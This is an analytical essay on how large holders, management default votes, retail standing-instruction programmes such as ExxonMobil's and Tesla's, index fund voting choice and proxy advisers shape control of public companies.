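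Retail turnout may have recovered a little in 2026. Randall (2026) reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, using Broadridge's data, that retail holders owned 6 billion more shares than in the previous season and voted 2 billion more. The extra votes equal a third of the extra shares, which is above the 28 percent average for 2025, so the overall rate should have risen slightly. A rise this small would add only a little to the stake that a large holder needs.

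*De Facto Voting Power and the Value of Voting Rights* (Agarwal, Karakaş and colleagues, 2026) reports that turnout at a given company changes little over time, so a buyer who wants influence can estimate it in advance. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the voting premium, the part of a share's price that investors pay for its vote, is higher at companies with lower turnout. They used the 2010 change to brokers' voting authority to test whether turnout was the cause. They conclude that investors pay for effective voting power. Investors seem to know that the same stake gives them more influence when fewer other owners vote.

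### Shares that institutions report but do not vote

Published lists of the largest shareholders can also overstate how many votes could be cast against a large holder. Brav and Li (2026), in *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power*, compared the shares that investment managers report to regulators with the shares they actually vote. This comparison is possible for most managers only because the SEC has required them to disclose their votes on executive pay since July 2023. Institutions that vote at all vote an average of 77 percent of the shares they report. The average for the "Big Three" managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, is 73 percent.

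Brav and Li's 77 percent is close to Broadridge's 76.6 percent for 2025 only by coincidence, because the two figures are calculated differently. Broadridge adds up the shares in all institutional accounts and calculates the percentage that were voted. Brav and Li leave out institutions that never vote, calculate a percentage for each of the others, and take the average. They also count only votes cast by the manager. When a pension fund hires a manager but keeps its voting rights, the manager reports the shares, but the pension fund decides whether to vote them. Broadridge can record those votes, while Brav and Li's measure leaves them out.

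Brav and Li estimate that clients vote only about half of the shares that their managers leave unvoted.

In the largest companies, the ten largest institutions own about 45 percent of the shares but vote only about 38 percent. It takes roughly the twenty largest to vote 45 percent. This helps a founder or other large holder who votes every share, because the opponents most capable of acting together vote fewer shares than they own.

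The effect on the stake needed is modest, though. In a company where one holder has 22 percent, the other shareholders might cast votes equal to 60 percent of all shares if the ten largest institutions voted everything they report. The holder would then need about 31.7 percent of the others' votes for a majority. If the institutions leave seven of those 60 points uncast but their clients cast half of the seven, the holder needs about 30.5 percent. Low turnout among retail investors can help a large holder much more.

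The finding reduces the largest holder's voting weight if that holder is an institution. A manager that reports 10 percent of a company and votes 73 percent of its holding votes only 7.3 percent of the company's shares, so it needs a larger stake than a founder to have the same weight.

A serious contest for the board would not bring out many of the missing votes if Brav and Li are right about why those votes are missing. They think the main reason is contractual, because what advisers tell clients about who holds the voting rights strongly predicts whether the shares are voted. They found little sign that institutions vote a larger part of their holdings when the result is close or when a company makes up more of their portfolio.

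Iliev and Lowry (2026), in *Optional Shareholder Voting*, put more weight on incentives. They studied votes on executive pay at 7,021 meetings between 2023 and 2025. Only 44 percent of institutional managers voted at at least one company they held, and 33 percent had a stated policy of never voting. These figures count managers, many of them small, so they are compatible with the much higher percentages of shares voted. Managers voted on 42 percent of the smallest fifth of positions and 67 percent of the largest fifth.

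Their model applies the 100-share holder's reasoning to institutions. Research into a vote pays only if the value of the stake, multiplied by the chance of finding a problem and the proportional gain from fixing it, exceeds the cost of the research. With a $10 million stake, a one in ten chance and a 2 percent gain, a manager should spend up to $20,000. With a $100,000 stake and the same chance and gain, the limit is $200, and the manager will probably vote with the board or not vote.

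The two studies partly covered different shares. Iliev and Lowry used only the 88 percent of holdings over which managers report sole voting authority, which leaves out many of the arrangements that interested Brav and Li. Both studies rely on pay votes, which do not bind the board, so neither shows how many institutions would vote on who runs a company. At Standard Oil of Indiana, a year of publicity brought in votes from more than nine tenths of the shares, so a large holder would be unwise to count on low turnout in a well-publicized contest.

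### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil when it nominated four candidates for the company's twelve-member board in 2021. Three won seats. The fund argued that Exxon had earned poor returns on expensive projects and lacked a credible plan for a world that burned less oil. Exxon had just lost about $22 billion in a year, so even shareholders who cared little about the climate had reason to listen.

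Engine No. 1's own votes hardly mattered. At a turnout of 80 percent, a holder of 0.02 percent of the shares needs 49.99 percent of the other votes for a majority. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported at least some of the fund's candidates, and together they held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, roughly a thousand times as many as the fund did.

Low retail turnout makes this kind of victory easier to organise. According to Broadridge's 2025 figures, institutions hold 71 percent of the shares in the accounts it handles but cast about 87 percent of the votes. A challenger can therefore concentrate on persuading a fairly short list of professional investors. This helps a challenger with a good argument, but not one who wants to win by outvoting everyone, because those investors do vote.

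The size of the stake does affect whether a campaign is worth paying for. A shareholder with 0.02 percent of a company gains $200 for every $1 million the company's value rises. With that stake, Engine No. 1 would have needed Exxon's value to rise by $9 billion just to recover $1.8 million, the average challenger's budget in 2025, and a fight with a company of Exxon's size costs far more than average. The fund presumably had other reasons for its campaign, such as building its reputation.

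Engine No. 1 is therefore a poor example of a tiny stake controlling a company, because the other shareholders decided the outcome. The fund's 0.02 percent stake was enough to bring the matter to a vote, and in this case they voted the way the fund wanted.

### Blocked deals and negotiated seats

Several shareholders have recently stopped mergers that a board had accepted. In 2025 Two Seas Capital, which owned 6.2 percent of the data centre operator Core Scientific, campaigned against its sale to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Two Seas argued that the deal undervalued the company, and shareholders voted it down. At TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, a buyout proposed by management and the investment firm Blackstone failed after two investors with a combined 25 percent opposed it. Broadwood Partners, an investor in the eye-lens maker STAAR Surgical for 30 years with a 27.5 percent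 stake, led the opposition to its sale to Alcon, which failed to get enough votes in January 2026. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes all three cases.

The voting rule for mergers favours opponents. Under Delaware's default rule, a merger needs the votes of a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 80 percent of the shares vote, supporters still need more than 50 percent of all shares, so opponents with 30 percent can block the merger.

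The next table applies this rule and the ordinary rule for board elections to the stakes of five investors, assuming 80 percent turnout and no other large holder. One of the five, the hedge fund Pershing Square, held 14.2 percent of Canadian Pacific Railway and wanted to replace the railway's chief executive.

| Investor | Stake | Other votes needed to win a board election | Other votes needed to block a merger |
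|---|---|---|---|
| Engine No. 1 | 0.02 percent | 49.99 percent | 37 percent |
| Two Seas | 6.2 percent | 46 percent | 32 percent |
| Pershing Square | 14.2 percent | 39 percent | 24 percent |
| Musk | 21.9 percent | 31 percent | 14 percent |
| Broadwood | 27.5 percent | 24 percent | 5 percent |

The same stake can dominate one kind of vote but depend on other shareholders' support in another. To block a merger, Two Seas had to persuade nearly one in three of the other voters. Musk would have needed about the same share to win a board election, although his stake was more than three times as large. Broadwood needed only one in twenty of the other voters to block the sale of STAAR, and it could have stopped the sale alone if fewer than 77.5 percent of the company's shares had voted. STAAR postponed its meeting several times, presumably to look for more votes.

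Activist investors now seldom win board seats through a vote. In the first quarter of 2026 they won 45 seats, 41 of them through settlements, according to Barclays figures cited by the Forum. The Forum attributes this largely to uncertainty. Companies and challengers have both found elections harder to predict since the universal proxy card was introduced and since large institutions and the firms that advise them changed how they decide.

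By June 1, 2026, eleven contests for board seats at American companies worth at least $250 million had ended. Only one reached a vote, at the grocery chain Ingles Markets, where Summer Road won the single seat it sought. Six ended in settlements, five of which gave the activist at least one seat. In three, the activist withdrew with nothing, and in one its nominations turned out to be invalid. Activists gained at least one seat in six of the eleven, a respectable record for minority holders, though they choose which companies to target.

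Activsts lose some of the fights they start. Biglari Holdings campaigned against two directors of the restaurant company Jack in the Box in 2026, and shareholders re-elected both. Activists who are good at persuading institutions probably do better than others with the same stake, so it is hard to infer from their results how large a stake is needed.

### Whether these victories amount to control

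*Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) puts hedge funds and founders who run their companies in one class of "high-influence shareholders", and argues that both increasingly dominate companies while holding much less than a majority of the shares. To a director under pressure, the two have a lot in common. But a founder with 25 percent of the votes can count on them at every meeting, while a fund with 2 percent has to win nearly all of its majority from other shareholders each time.

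Engine No. 1 could not choose Exxon's board. It nominated four candidates for twelve seats, and other shareholders decided to elect three of them. If the fund had returned a year later with a bad idea, its 0.02 percent stake would not have helped it. Two Seas defeated the Core Scientific merger without choosing any directors, and the company's existing board remained free to look for a different deal.

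Pershing Square's campaign at Canadian Pacific came closer to working control. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) describes how the fund built its stake over three months in late 2011, lobbied directors, criticised management in public and then sought proxies. The board resisted, but by the annual meeting in May 2012 the chief executive and five directors had stepped aside. The fund got the strategy and the change of leadership it wanted, but it still needed other shareholders to agree, or the directors to believe they would.

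Bishop and colleagues point out that Delaware's new statute treats persuasion, proxy contests and a few board seats as influence rather than control. This makes investors' legal duties clear, but it does not settle who has working control, because the statute would treat a 30 percent holder who could win almost any election the same way.

Blocking can amount to control when it leaves a company with no alternative. In the 2018 *Basho* case, which Laster discusses, a private equity firm held preferred shares that let it veto a technology company's attempts to raise money. The firm used the veto until the company was desperate, then imposed a financing on terms that greatly favoured itself. The court found that the firm had exercised control. Broadwood's stake in STAAR was enough to stop a sale, but a holder who can only block mergers cannot force a solvent company to take any particular action.

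Repeated victories are harder to classify. In 2026, a year after Elliott won its two seats at Phillips 66, two existing directors retired and the company added two more whom Elliott backed but who were independent of the fund. At Norwegian Cruise Line, Elliott publicly demanded new directors and a new business plan, and five independent directors joined the board. The Forum observes that the largest activists no longer need to nominate anyone to get such results. Directors who expect Elliott to win an election may give way before it is held, and Elliott's power then depends on their forecast of how other shareholders would vote. If those shareholders stopped agreeing with Elliott, its own shares would not be enough to keep its candidates on the board.

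## Management control through votes given by default

Elliott has to persuade other shareholders, or convince directors that it could. Managers often have an easier task, because many shareholders never decide how to vote and some of their votes go to management by default.

Whoever receives, by default, the votes of shareholders who do not deliberate can control a company without owning any of it. Suppose holders of 60 percent of the shares study the ballot and vote, while holders of the other 40 percent pay no attention. If the 40 percent are not voted, a challenger needs just over half of the 60 percent to win. If they are voted for management, the challenger needs more than 50 of the 60, or over five-sixths.

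More generally, let *d* be the percentage of shares that management votes by default, and *v* the percentage whose holders decide for themselves and vote. A challenger then needs more than

½ × (1 + *d*/*v*)

of the deliberate votes. Once *d* is larger than *v*, management wins even if everyone who has thought about the question opposes it. In an election, default votes count for as much as votes from shares that the managers own. The managers did not have to buy them, but they can also lose them.

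### How the proxy committee renewed the board

In the procedure Means described, the sitting directors appointed a proxy committee, and shareholders who signed the company's form transferred their votes to it. The committee used those votes to elect the next board, which appointed the next committee.

Shareholders who threw away the proxy form did little to weaken management's control. In an ordinary year nobody else was collecting proxies, so the proxy committee cast nearly all the votes, whether holders of 90 percent or only 55 percent of the shares had signed. Under Delaware law today, the board stays in place even if a meeting fails for lack of a quorum, because directors serve until their successors are elected.

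Directors could therefore govern the Pennsylvania Railroad with less than 1 percent of its shares. At United States Steel, the country's largest industrial company, the directors together owned 1.4 percent in 1928, and no shareholder had as much as 1 percent.

Means thought that shareholders in such companies could usually only rubber-stamp the managers' decisions. Occasionally they could take sides in a fight to oust the managers, but the winners would then take over the same proxy machinery, and removing them would require another fight.

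But managers could not rely on default votes in a crisis. When a group led by Cyrus Eaton built up a minority interest in the steelmaker Youngstown Sheet & Tube, the managers had to yield or find support elsewhere. They sought a merger with Bethlehem Steel, apparently preferring to give up the company's independence rather than give way to Eaton's group.

### What has changed since Means wrote

Top executives now have less say over who joins the board. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors (those without significant ties to the company). Independent directors must also choose or recommend the board's nominees, but they still sit on the current board themselves.

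The universal proxy card changed contested elections more directly, but it makes no difference to people who don't fill it in.

The proxy committee survives in a milder form. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Targets Rule 14a-8 and Proxy Mechanics in Pair of New Proposals* (2026) explains that a company's proxy card typically names the company's own representatives and authorises them to vote as the signer directs. If a shareholder signs the card without marking any choices, the representatives normally vote the shares as the board recommends. They may also have discretionary authority to vote on matters that the card does not list.

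The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, proposed in September 2026, would let companies use that discretion more often on proposals that a shareholder presents at the meeting but the company has left out of its materials. Holders could refuse this discretion for their own shares, but the company would have it if they did nothing. The SEC's plan would also abolish the federal rule that makes companies put eligible shareholder proposals on the ballot, so shareholders might present more proposals at the meeting instead.

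Another default lets brokers vote the shares of clients who give no instructions, but regulators have narrowed it, most importantly by excluding director elections. Proskauer, a law firm, says this has made it harder for companies with many retail holders to get measures passed. That gave these companies a reason to look for a replacement for the lost broker votes.

### Exxon's standing instruction

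Federal rules adopted after Means wrote required boards to ask for new proxies each year. A proxy may not authorize votes at more than one meeting, or at any annual meeting except the next one, according to Cozen O'Connor's *SEC Permits Retail Shareholder Voting Programs for Proxy Matters* (2025). These rules were an obstacle to standing voting instructions, which tell a company how to vote a holder's shares at every future meeting until the holder cancels them.

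The SEC had already asked for views on the idea in 2010, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*. The law firm Gunster attributes the long delay to a concern that shareholders cannot cast an informed vote unless they review the materials for each meeting.

On September 15, 2025, the SEC's staff sent ExxonMobil a no-action letter, an assurance that they would not recommend enforcement against the company if it ran its retail voting programme as described. Retail investors can enrol whether they hold shares in their own names or through a bank or broker, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025). Exxon then votes their shares as its board recommends.

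Participants choose whether the instruction covers all matters or all except contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or divestiture that legally needs shareholders' approval, according to GableGotwals' *ExxonMobil Breaks New Ground with Retail Voting Program Authorized by SEC*. They can leave at no cost, or override the instruction by voting at a particular meeting. SEC staff relied on these terms, the annual reminders to participants, and the exclusion of institutions, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025).

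Only the broader option gives management more control over contested board elections. A holder who excludes those elections still votes with the board on executive pay and shareholder proposals, but the holder's shares go unvoted in a contested election unless he or she submits a vote.

Retail investors held almost 40 percent of Exxon's shares but voted only a quarter of them at the last annual meeting before the letter (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2025), so unvoted retail shares made up nearly 30 percent of the company. If the holders of a tenth of those unvoted shares enrolled for all matters, the board would begin every contest with almost 3 percent of all votes, nearly 150 times Engine No. 1's stake at the start of its campaign.

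Davis Polk, which helped Exxon develop the programme, said that it "aims to boost proxy voting by retail investors" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Backs Exxon Plan to Allow Auto Vote For Retail Investors*, 2025). Debevoise's *From Persuasion to Enrollment* (2025) emphasises the effect on contests, because the programme turns a generally passive group of shareholders into a "management-aligned voting bloc". Both descriptions are accurate, since the programme raises turnout but only for management's side.

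### The Goldman Sachs and Tesla letters

Lawyers at first read the Exxon letter cautiously. In *SEC Gives Green Light to ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Program*, Lyman, Erekson and colleagues (2025) wrote that the relief was based narrowly on the facts Exxon had presented. A company that wanted different terms could not be sure SEC staff would accept them.

Goldman Sachs received its own letter from the SEC staff on September 28, 2026. The terms in *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (SEC, 2026) resemble Exxon's. Participants can override the instruction on any single proposal, and they still receive the proxy statement for each meeting.

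Goldman planned to invite its own employees to enrol. Employees may hesitate to refuse management their votes if management can see who has refused, a problem that Standard Oil of Indiana's employees would have recognised in 1929. Goldman promised not to suggest that enrolment was a condition of employment or partnership, not to consider it in decisions on pay or promotion, and to take reasonable measures against misuse of the enrolment records. Current employees and former partners together hold more than 7.6 percent of the bank, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026).

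Tesla's letter came a day later and mattered more, because the staff extended its relief to any company that runs a programme the same way. Tesla also lets people enrol at any time, not only around a particular meeting. *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's request described broker-run "Hubs" where an investor could join every participating company's programme at once. One decision at a hub could therefore commit an investor's votes at dozens of companies.

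Tesla offers the same two scopes as Exxon, and the only instruction participants can give is to vote with the board. The company casts their votes as soon as it files its final proxy statement with the SEC, before shareholders have received the statement and seen what they are voting on. Participants can change their votes afterwards. The broader option would cover any merger that needed shareholders' approval, such as the combination with SpaceX that Musk has repeatedly hinted at.

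On October 8 the staff answered some remaining questions in guidance, which Hunter summarises. Companies do not have to offer a programme, and a company that offers one does not have to include an alternative to voting with the board, such as a standing instruction to vote against it. With certain caveats, a company may let participants follow a third party's recommendations instead of the board's. The third party could in principle be an investor group, a proxy adviser or an AI system.

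### How many companies and shareholders have joined

By June 2026, the AI firm BigBear.ai was the only public company besides Exxon with a programme, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The 2026 voting season therefore offers little evidence about how many shareholders will enrol or how often they will override their instructions.

Cost is one likely reason. Participation is free for shareholders, but the company has to pay for the infrastructure, work with intermediaries and manage the reminders (Sidley, 2025). It also has to keep enrolling new owners if retail investors trade many of its shares during the year (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Applying A Retail Voting Program in Practice*). The programme may hardly change voting results at a company whose votes are concentrated in a few large institutions.

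Tesla's version should reduce some of these costs, since enrolment is continuous and brokers could handle many companies together. Seeking retail votes without a programme is also expensive. Tesla spent more than $2 million on it for its last two annual meetings, according to 中财网's Chinese-language report *SEC批准特斯拉自动投票计划 活动人士担忧* (2026). More companies may therefore adopt programmes for 2027, though that is a guess.

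### What enrolment would add to management's votes

A hypothetical company shows how much enrolment could matter. Retail investors own 30 percent of its shares and institutions own 70 percent. Each group votes at its 2025 rate, about 28 percent of shares for retail investors and 77 percent for institutions. Retail investors who vote support the board nine times out of ten, the rate Exxon reported for its own retail investors over five years.

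Suppose that holders of 10 percent of the retail shares enrol for all matters. Management then votes 3 percent of the company's shares. If the people who enrol are typical retail holders, they were already voting 28 percent of these shares, mostly for the board, so the board gains votes equal to only about 2.2 percent of all shares.

| Retail shares enrolled | Enrolled shares as a percentage of the company | Extra votes for management, as a percentage of all shares | Percentage of institutions' votes that a challenger needs |
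|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| 5 percent | 1.5 | 1.1 | 57 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 2.2 | 58 |
| 25 percent | 7.5 | 5.6 | 62 |
| 50 percent | 15 | 11.2 | 67 |

At 10 percent enrolment, a challenger would have to win about two more percentage points of the institutions' votes, which would change only close elections. At 50 percent, the challenger would need two thirds of the institutions' votes, which would be very difficult, but nothing so far suggests that half of a company's retail shares would enrol.

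The gain also depends on who joins. Management would gain the full 3 percent if everyone who enrols at the 10 percent level had previously not voted, but only an earlier and more reliable count if they had all been voting with the board anyway. Participants who exclude contested elections add nothing to management's votes in a proxy fight.

The effect looks larger if no institution has a big stake. In the earlier example of a company with one 5 percent investor and 95,000 small holders, the investor would almost never lose if everyone else voted by coin toss. If 6 percent of the small holders enrolled, their standing instructions would give management 570,000 votes against the investor's 500,000. With the remaining holders still voting by coin toss, management would beat the investor about 99 percent of the time without owning a share. Real shareholders do not vote by coin toss, so the 99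 percent should not be taken literally, but standing instructions from a small fraction of holders can still offset the largest owner's stake.

Default votes would have had a less dramatic effect at Goldman. Hunter reports that in 2025 holders of roughly a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for the bank's two top executives, the strongest opposition on pay in its history, and that holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. About 50 percent of all shares therefore backed the board and 25 percent opposed it. Retail investors hold roughly 30 percent of the bank. If a tenth of their shares had been voted with the board instead of going unvoted, opposition would have fallen only from 33 to 32 percent of the votes cast. If all the unvoted shares had been voted with the board, opposition would have been 25 percent, still enough to embarrass the directors.

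### Free choice and the missing alternative

Supporters argue that the programmes give a voice to people who now have none. Zaba and Liekefett (2025), in *Retail Voting Programs*, call Exxon's programme a practical expansion of shareholder voice and stress that shareholders join voluntarily and can leave at any time. Exxon reasoned that its retail investors would welcome a simpler way to support the board's recommendations, since 90 percent of them had done so. Robinhood, a broker popular with individual investors, worked with Tesla on its programme, which Robinhood's chief executive said "empowers retail investors".

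Much of this is persuasive. Nobody loses a vote by declining to enrol, and someone who trusts the directors can reasonably leave the details to them. But Exxon's 90 percent describes only the retail investors who vote, and those who don't may think differently. In Hutzler's study, support for management fell after companies worked harder to get individuals to vote. People who choose a pro-management instruction presumably like management, so the programme could add the votes of the board's supporters among the non-voters while its critics still don't vote.

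The investor James McRitchie, who has long promoted shareholder proposals, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided". He would let people set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. The shareholder group As You Sow has since pressed Robinhood to expand its customers' voting choices, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026).

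The missing alternative matters most for pay votes and shareholder proposals, where a vote against the board has a clear meaning. It matters less in a contested election, because an instruction to oppose the board, given years in advance, would support any challenger, including a bad one. An instruction to follow a trusted third party would be better, and the October guidance allows it. But the company decides whether to offer that option, and its directors have little reason to give their opponents a standing bloc of votes.

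*Corporate Disenfranchisement* (Gramitto Ricci and Sautter, 2026) places Exxon's programme in a longer history in which insiders adapt to new forms of participation and keep their power, while shareholders keep formal rights that they can hardly use. It also cites a 2025 Texas law that requires a shareholder to own $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the company, whichever is less, to make a proposal. Among American families that own stock directly, the median holding is $15,000. The timing supports the paper's argument, since the SEC made it easier for shareholders to vote with the board while withdrawing from its role in disputes over shareholder proposals. But standing instructions and limits on proposals are separate policies, and a fair programme could exist alongside generous proposal rights.

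### When a default that holders can cancel amounts to control

Enrolled holders can take their votes back, so management has no legal right to them. Holders could also revoke the proxies that Means described, but he still considered managers who relied on those proxies to be in control. In practice, management's control depends on how many holders would take their votes back if someone challenged the board.

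An override costs management twice, because it loses a vote and the challenger gains one. If *d* percent of the shares are enrolled for all matters and a fraction *r* of them switch to the challenger, management's remaining advantage is

*d* × (1 − 2*r*).

If 10 percent of the shares are enrolled to vote with management by default, management starts 10 percentage points ahead. Its lead falls to 5 points if holders of a quarter of those shares vote against it instead, and disappears if holders of half do. If holders cancel their enrollment and don't vote, the lead shrinks by one vote per share instead of two.

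Few holders are likely to override their instructions in ordinary years. Rational apathy, which keeps small holders from studying the ballot, also discourages those who have enrolled from checking whether the board still deserves support. An annual reminder makes it easier to cancel the instruction, but holders must still work out whether they should. Debevoise therefore expects activists to have difficulty persuading retail holders to override, and their campaigns to become more costly and complex.

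A bitter public contest like the one at Standard Oil of Indiana could bring many more. Enrolled holders still receive the proxy materials, and in such a contest they would probably hear from both sides several times.

It also matters why people remain enrolled, even though their votes would be the same in an uneventful year. If they follow the board because they approve of it, and would stop if it performed badly, management has to keep earning their support. If they would remain enrolled however badly the board performed, their votes work like a stake that management owns. Those votes give management working control if the default covers contested elections and is large enough to decide them.

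## Directing votes without owning the shares: fund managers, proxy advisers and AI systems

Like managers who collect default votes, fund managers, proxy advisers and AI systems can direct votes that belong to others. A fund manager votes shares bought with savers' money. A proxy adviser sells institutional investors recommendations on how to vote, and some investors now get recommendations from an AI system instead.

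Shareholders who have never met may vote the same way because they rely on the same source. Suppose holders of 20 percent of the votes cast always follow one adviser, and all other voters ignore it. A proposal then gets 20 percentage points more support if the adviser supports it than if the adviser opposes it. Conversely, if reversing a recommendation would change support by 20 points, the adviser affects the result as much as a shareholder who casts 20 percent of the votes, as long as clients keep following its advice.

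### Index funds as voting blocs

An index fund buys the shares in a published index, such as the S&P 500, and does not try to pick the best companies. Savers own the fund and the fund owns the shares, but the fund's manager usually decides how to vote them, so one office may vote on behalf of millions of people.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of ExxonMobil's shares when Engine No. 1 challenged its board. If they had voted those shares as a bloc and turnout had been 80 percent, their side would have needed a third of the other votes to win. Brav and Li estimate that these managers vote about 73 percent of the shares they report. On that estimate, the bloc would have been about 15 percent of the company's shares, and its side would have needed about 39 percent of the other votes.

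But the three managers make their decisions separately, so it is safer to treat each as its own bloc. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* states that the firm does not act collectively with other shareholders or follow any proxy research firm's recommendations. BlackRock's clients held about $8.9 trillion of public equities in June 2026, more than 90 percent of it in index strategies.

By 2026 BlackRock had also divided its own votes between two stewardship teams, which vote, talk to companies and each set their own policies. One team covers index funds and the other works with managers who pick shares. This split does little to break up the bloc, because the index team covers more than nine tenths of the assets. Its standard policies still govern more than three quarters of all the equities BlackRock's clients hold.

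The index team has just over 60 people, and in the year to June 2026 it voted on more than 154,000 proposals, or about 2,500 per person. It supported management on about 88 percent of all proposals and in about 91 percent of director elections. In an ordinary year, these votes strengthen the people already in charge, much as the votes of bank trust departments did in the 1960s. But management cannot count on them in a contest, as the Exxon vote showed.

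### Letting savers choose a policy

Managers have responded to political pressure over this power by offering voting choice, also called pass-through voting. Savers pick a voting policy, and the manager applies it to their portion of the fund's shares. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier. At BlackRock, clients with about $923 billion used the programme, out of $3.96 trillion eligible.

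Vanguard's programme is aimed more at individuals. Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participants with $151 billion, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Participants held nearly 4 percent of the about $4 trillion that was eligible. The table gives the percentage of participating assets under each policy.

| Policy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 24 | 38 |
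| Follow the fund's own policy | 35 | 28 |
| Egan-Jones policy focused on wealth | 23 | 22 |
| Glass Lewis policy on environmental, social and governance issues | 18 | 12 |
| Copy the proportions of other shareholders' votes | 1 | 1 |

Suppose eligible Vanguard funds own 10 percent of a company. At the 2026 participation rate, savers choose the voting policy for less than 0.4 percent of the company's shares, including about 0.14 percent whose votes automatically follow the board. If every saver took part and chose policies in the same proportions, the votes of 3.8 percent of the company's shares would automatically follow the board, and Vanguard's own policy would govern only 2.8 percent.

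In *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, Brav, Li and colleagues (2025) recalculated close votes from 2024 and 2025 as though the programme had covered all of Vanguard's indexed assets, and sixteen results changed. In 2024, two proposals that Vanguard had supported against management would have failed, because so many participants had chosen to vote with the board. In 2025, wider coverage would mostly have helped challengers, because Vanguard had been voting against them.

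This suggests that voting choice would weaken Vanguard's bloc without consistently favouring either side. The calculation assumes that the remaining savers would choose the same policies as the early volunteers, which is doubtful. Support for the board-aligned policy has also risen sharply since 2025, so repeating the calculation with the 2026 mix of policy choices would probably give a result more favourable to management.

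Half a million savers choosing from a menu of policies still do not vote independently of one another. Everyone who picks the Egan-Jones policy votes the same way on each proposal at a company, and if Egan-Jones revises the policy, all their votes change with it. The programme splits one large bloc into several smaller ones, some of them directed by proxy advisers.

### What the SEC allowed in December 2026

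Index fund managers may now give up much of their voting role. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, as updated on December 2, 2026, confirms that a manager and a client with a passive strategy may agree that the manager will not vote at all, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested elections. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must consent to it.

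Almazora explains that the guidance also covers pass-through voting and mirror voting. Under mirror voting, a manager casts a fund's votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders cast theirs. For example, if the other shareholders split 60 to 40, the manager splits the fund's votes 60 to 40.

Mirror voting strengthens a large holder, although it looks neutral. Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of a company, index funds own another 20 percent, and other holders with 45 percent of the shares also vote. If the funds make their own decisions, the founder needs about 35 percent of everyone else's votes, including the funds', to win a board election. If the funds split their votes in the same proportions as all other votes cast, they cannot change who wins, and the founder needs only about 28 percent of the other holders' votes. The figure is the same if the funds abstain.

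When a merger needs the votes of a majority of all shares, a fund that abstains to stay out of the decision makes the merger much harder to approve. If funds holding 35 percent of the shares abstain, 77 percent of the other shares must support the merger (50 of the remaining 65 percent). If the funds mirror the other shareholders' votes, 59 percent is enough.

Abstentions count towards a quorum. The SEC cites an estimate by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy that about 3 percent of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds took no part. Most companies could therefore hold their meetings without these funds, but fewer shareholders would decide the results.

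### How many votes an ISS recommendation moves

Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 percent of the market for proxy advice. Regulators helped create that market. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly 2026), by the director of the SEC's investment management division, traces the demand for advice to a 1988 letter in which the Labor Department treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to clients. The SEC adopted a similar principle in 2003, and managers gradually came to believe they had to vote on everything. Buying recommendations was the cheapest way to do that. SEC staff had also indicated that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by handing votes to an adviser.

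Daly complains that advisers can now influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". Researchers disagree about how much influence advisers have. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan estimated that an ISS recommendation moved only 6 to 10 percent of the votes in uncontested director elections. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found that a negative recommendation on executive pay reduced support by about 25 percentage points. The political scientist Andy Hall cites research in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* (2026) that puts the effect at about 20 points.

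Each estimate can be treated as the size of a bloc. The table's last column gives the percentage of the other votes that ISS's side would need for a majority.

| Source of the estimate | Votes moved, as a percentage of those cast | Other votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choi, Fisch and Kahan | 6 to 10 | 44 to 47 percent |
| Research cited by Hall | 20 | 38 percent |
| Malenko and Shen | 25 | 33 percent |

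Estimates of ISS's influence on shareholder votes range from about that of Two Seas, with its 6.2 percent of Core Scientific, to close to that of Musk at Tesla. But the highest estimate comes from non-binding votes on pay, and ISS can only recommend a choice between the options on the ballot.

The estimates differ so much partly because it is hard to tell influence from agreement. Suppose ISS opposes a chief executive's pay because it doubled while the share price halved, and 45 percent of the votes are against it. At a similar company where ISS supports the pay, only 5 percent are against. Many shareholders would have objected to the first executive's pay anyway, so ISS did not necessarily cause the 40-point gap. An adviser with no influence could appear powerful if its judgement usually matched the shareholders'.

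Choi, Fisch and Kahan controlled for other factors that might affect the vote, such as the company's performance and governance. This greatly reduced the apparent effect of ISS's recommendations. The method works only if they measured every important factor that both ISS and the shareholders noticed.

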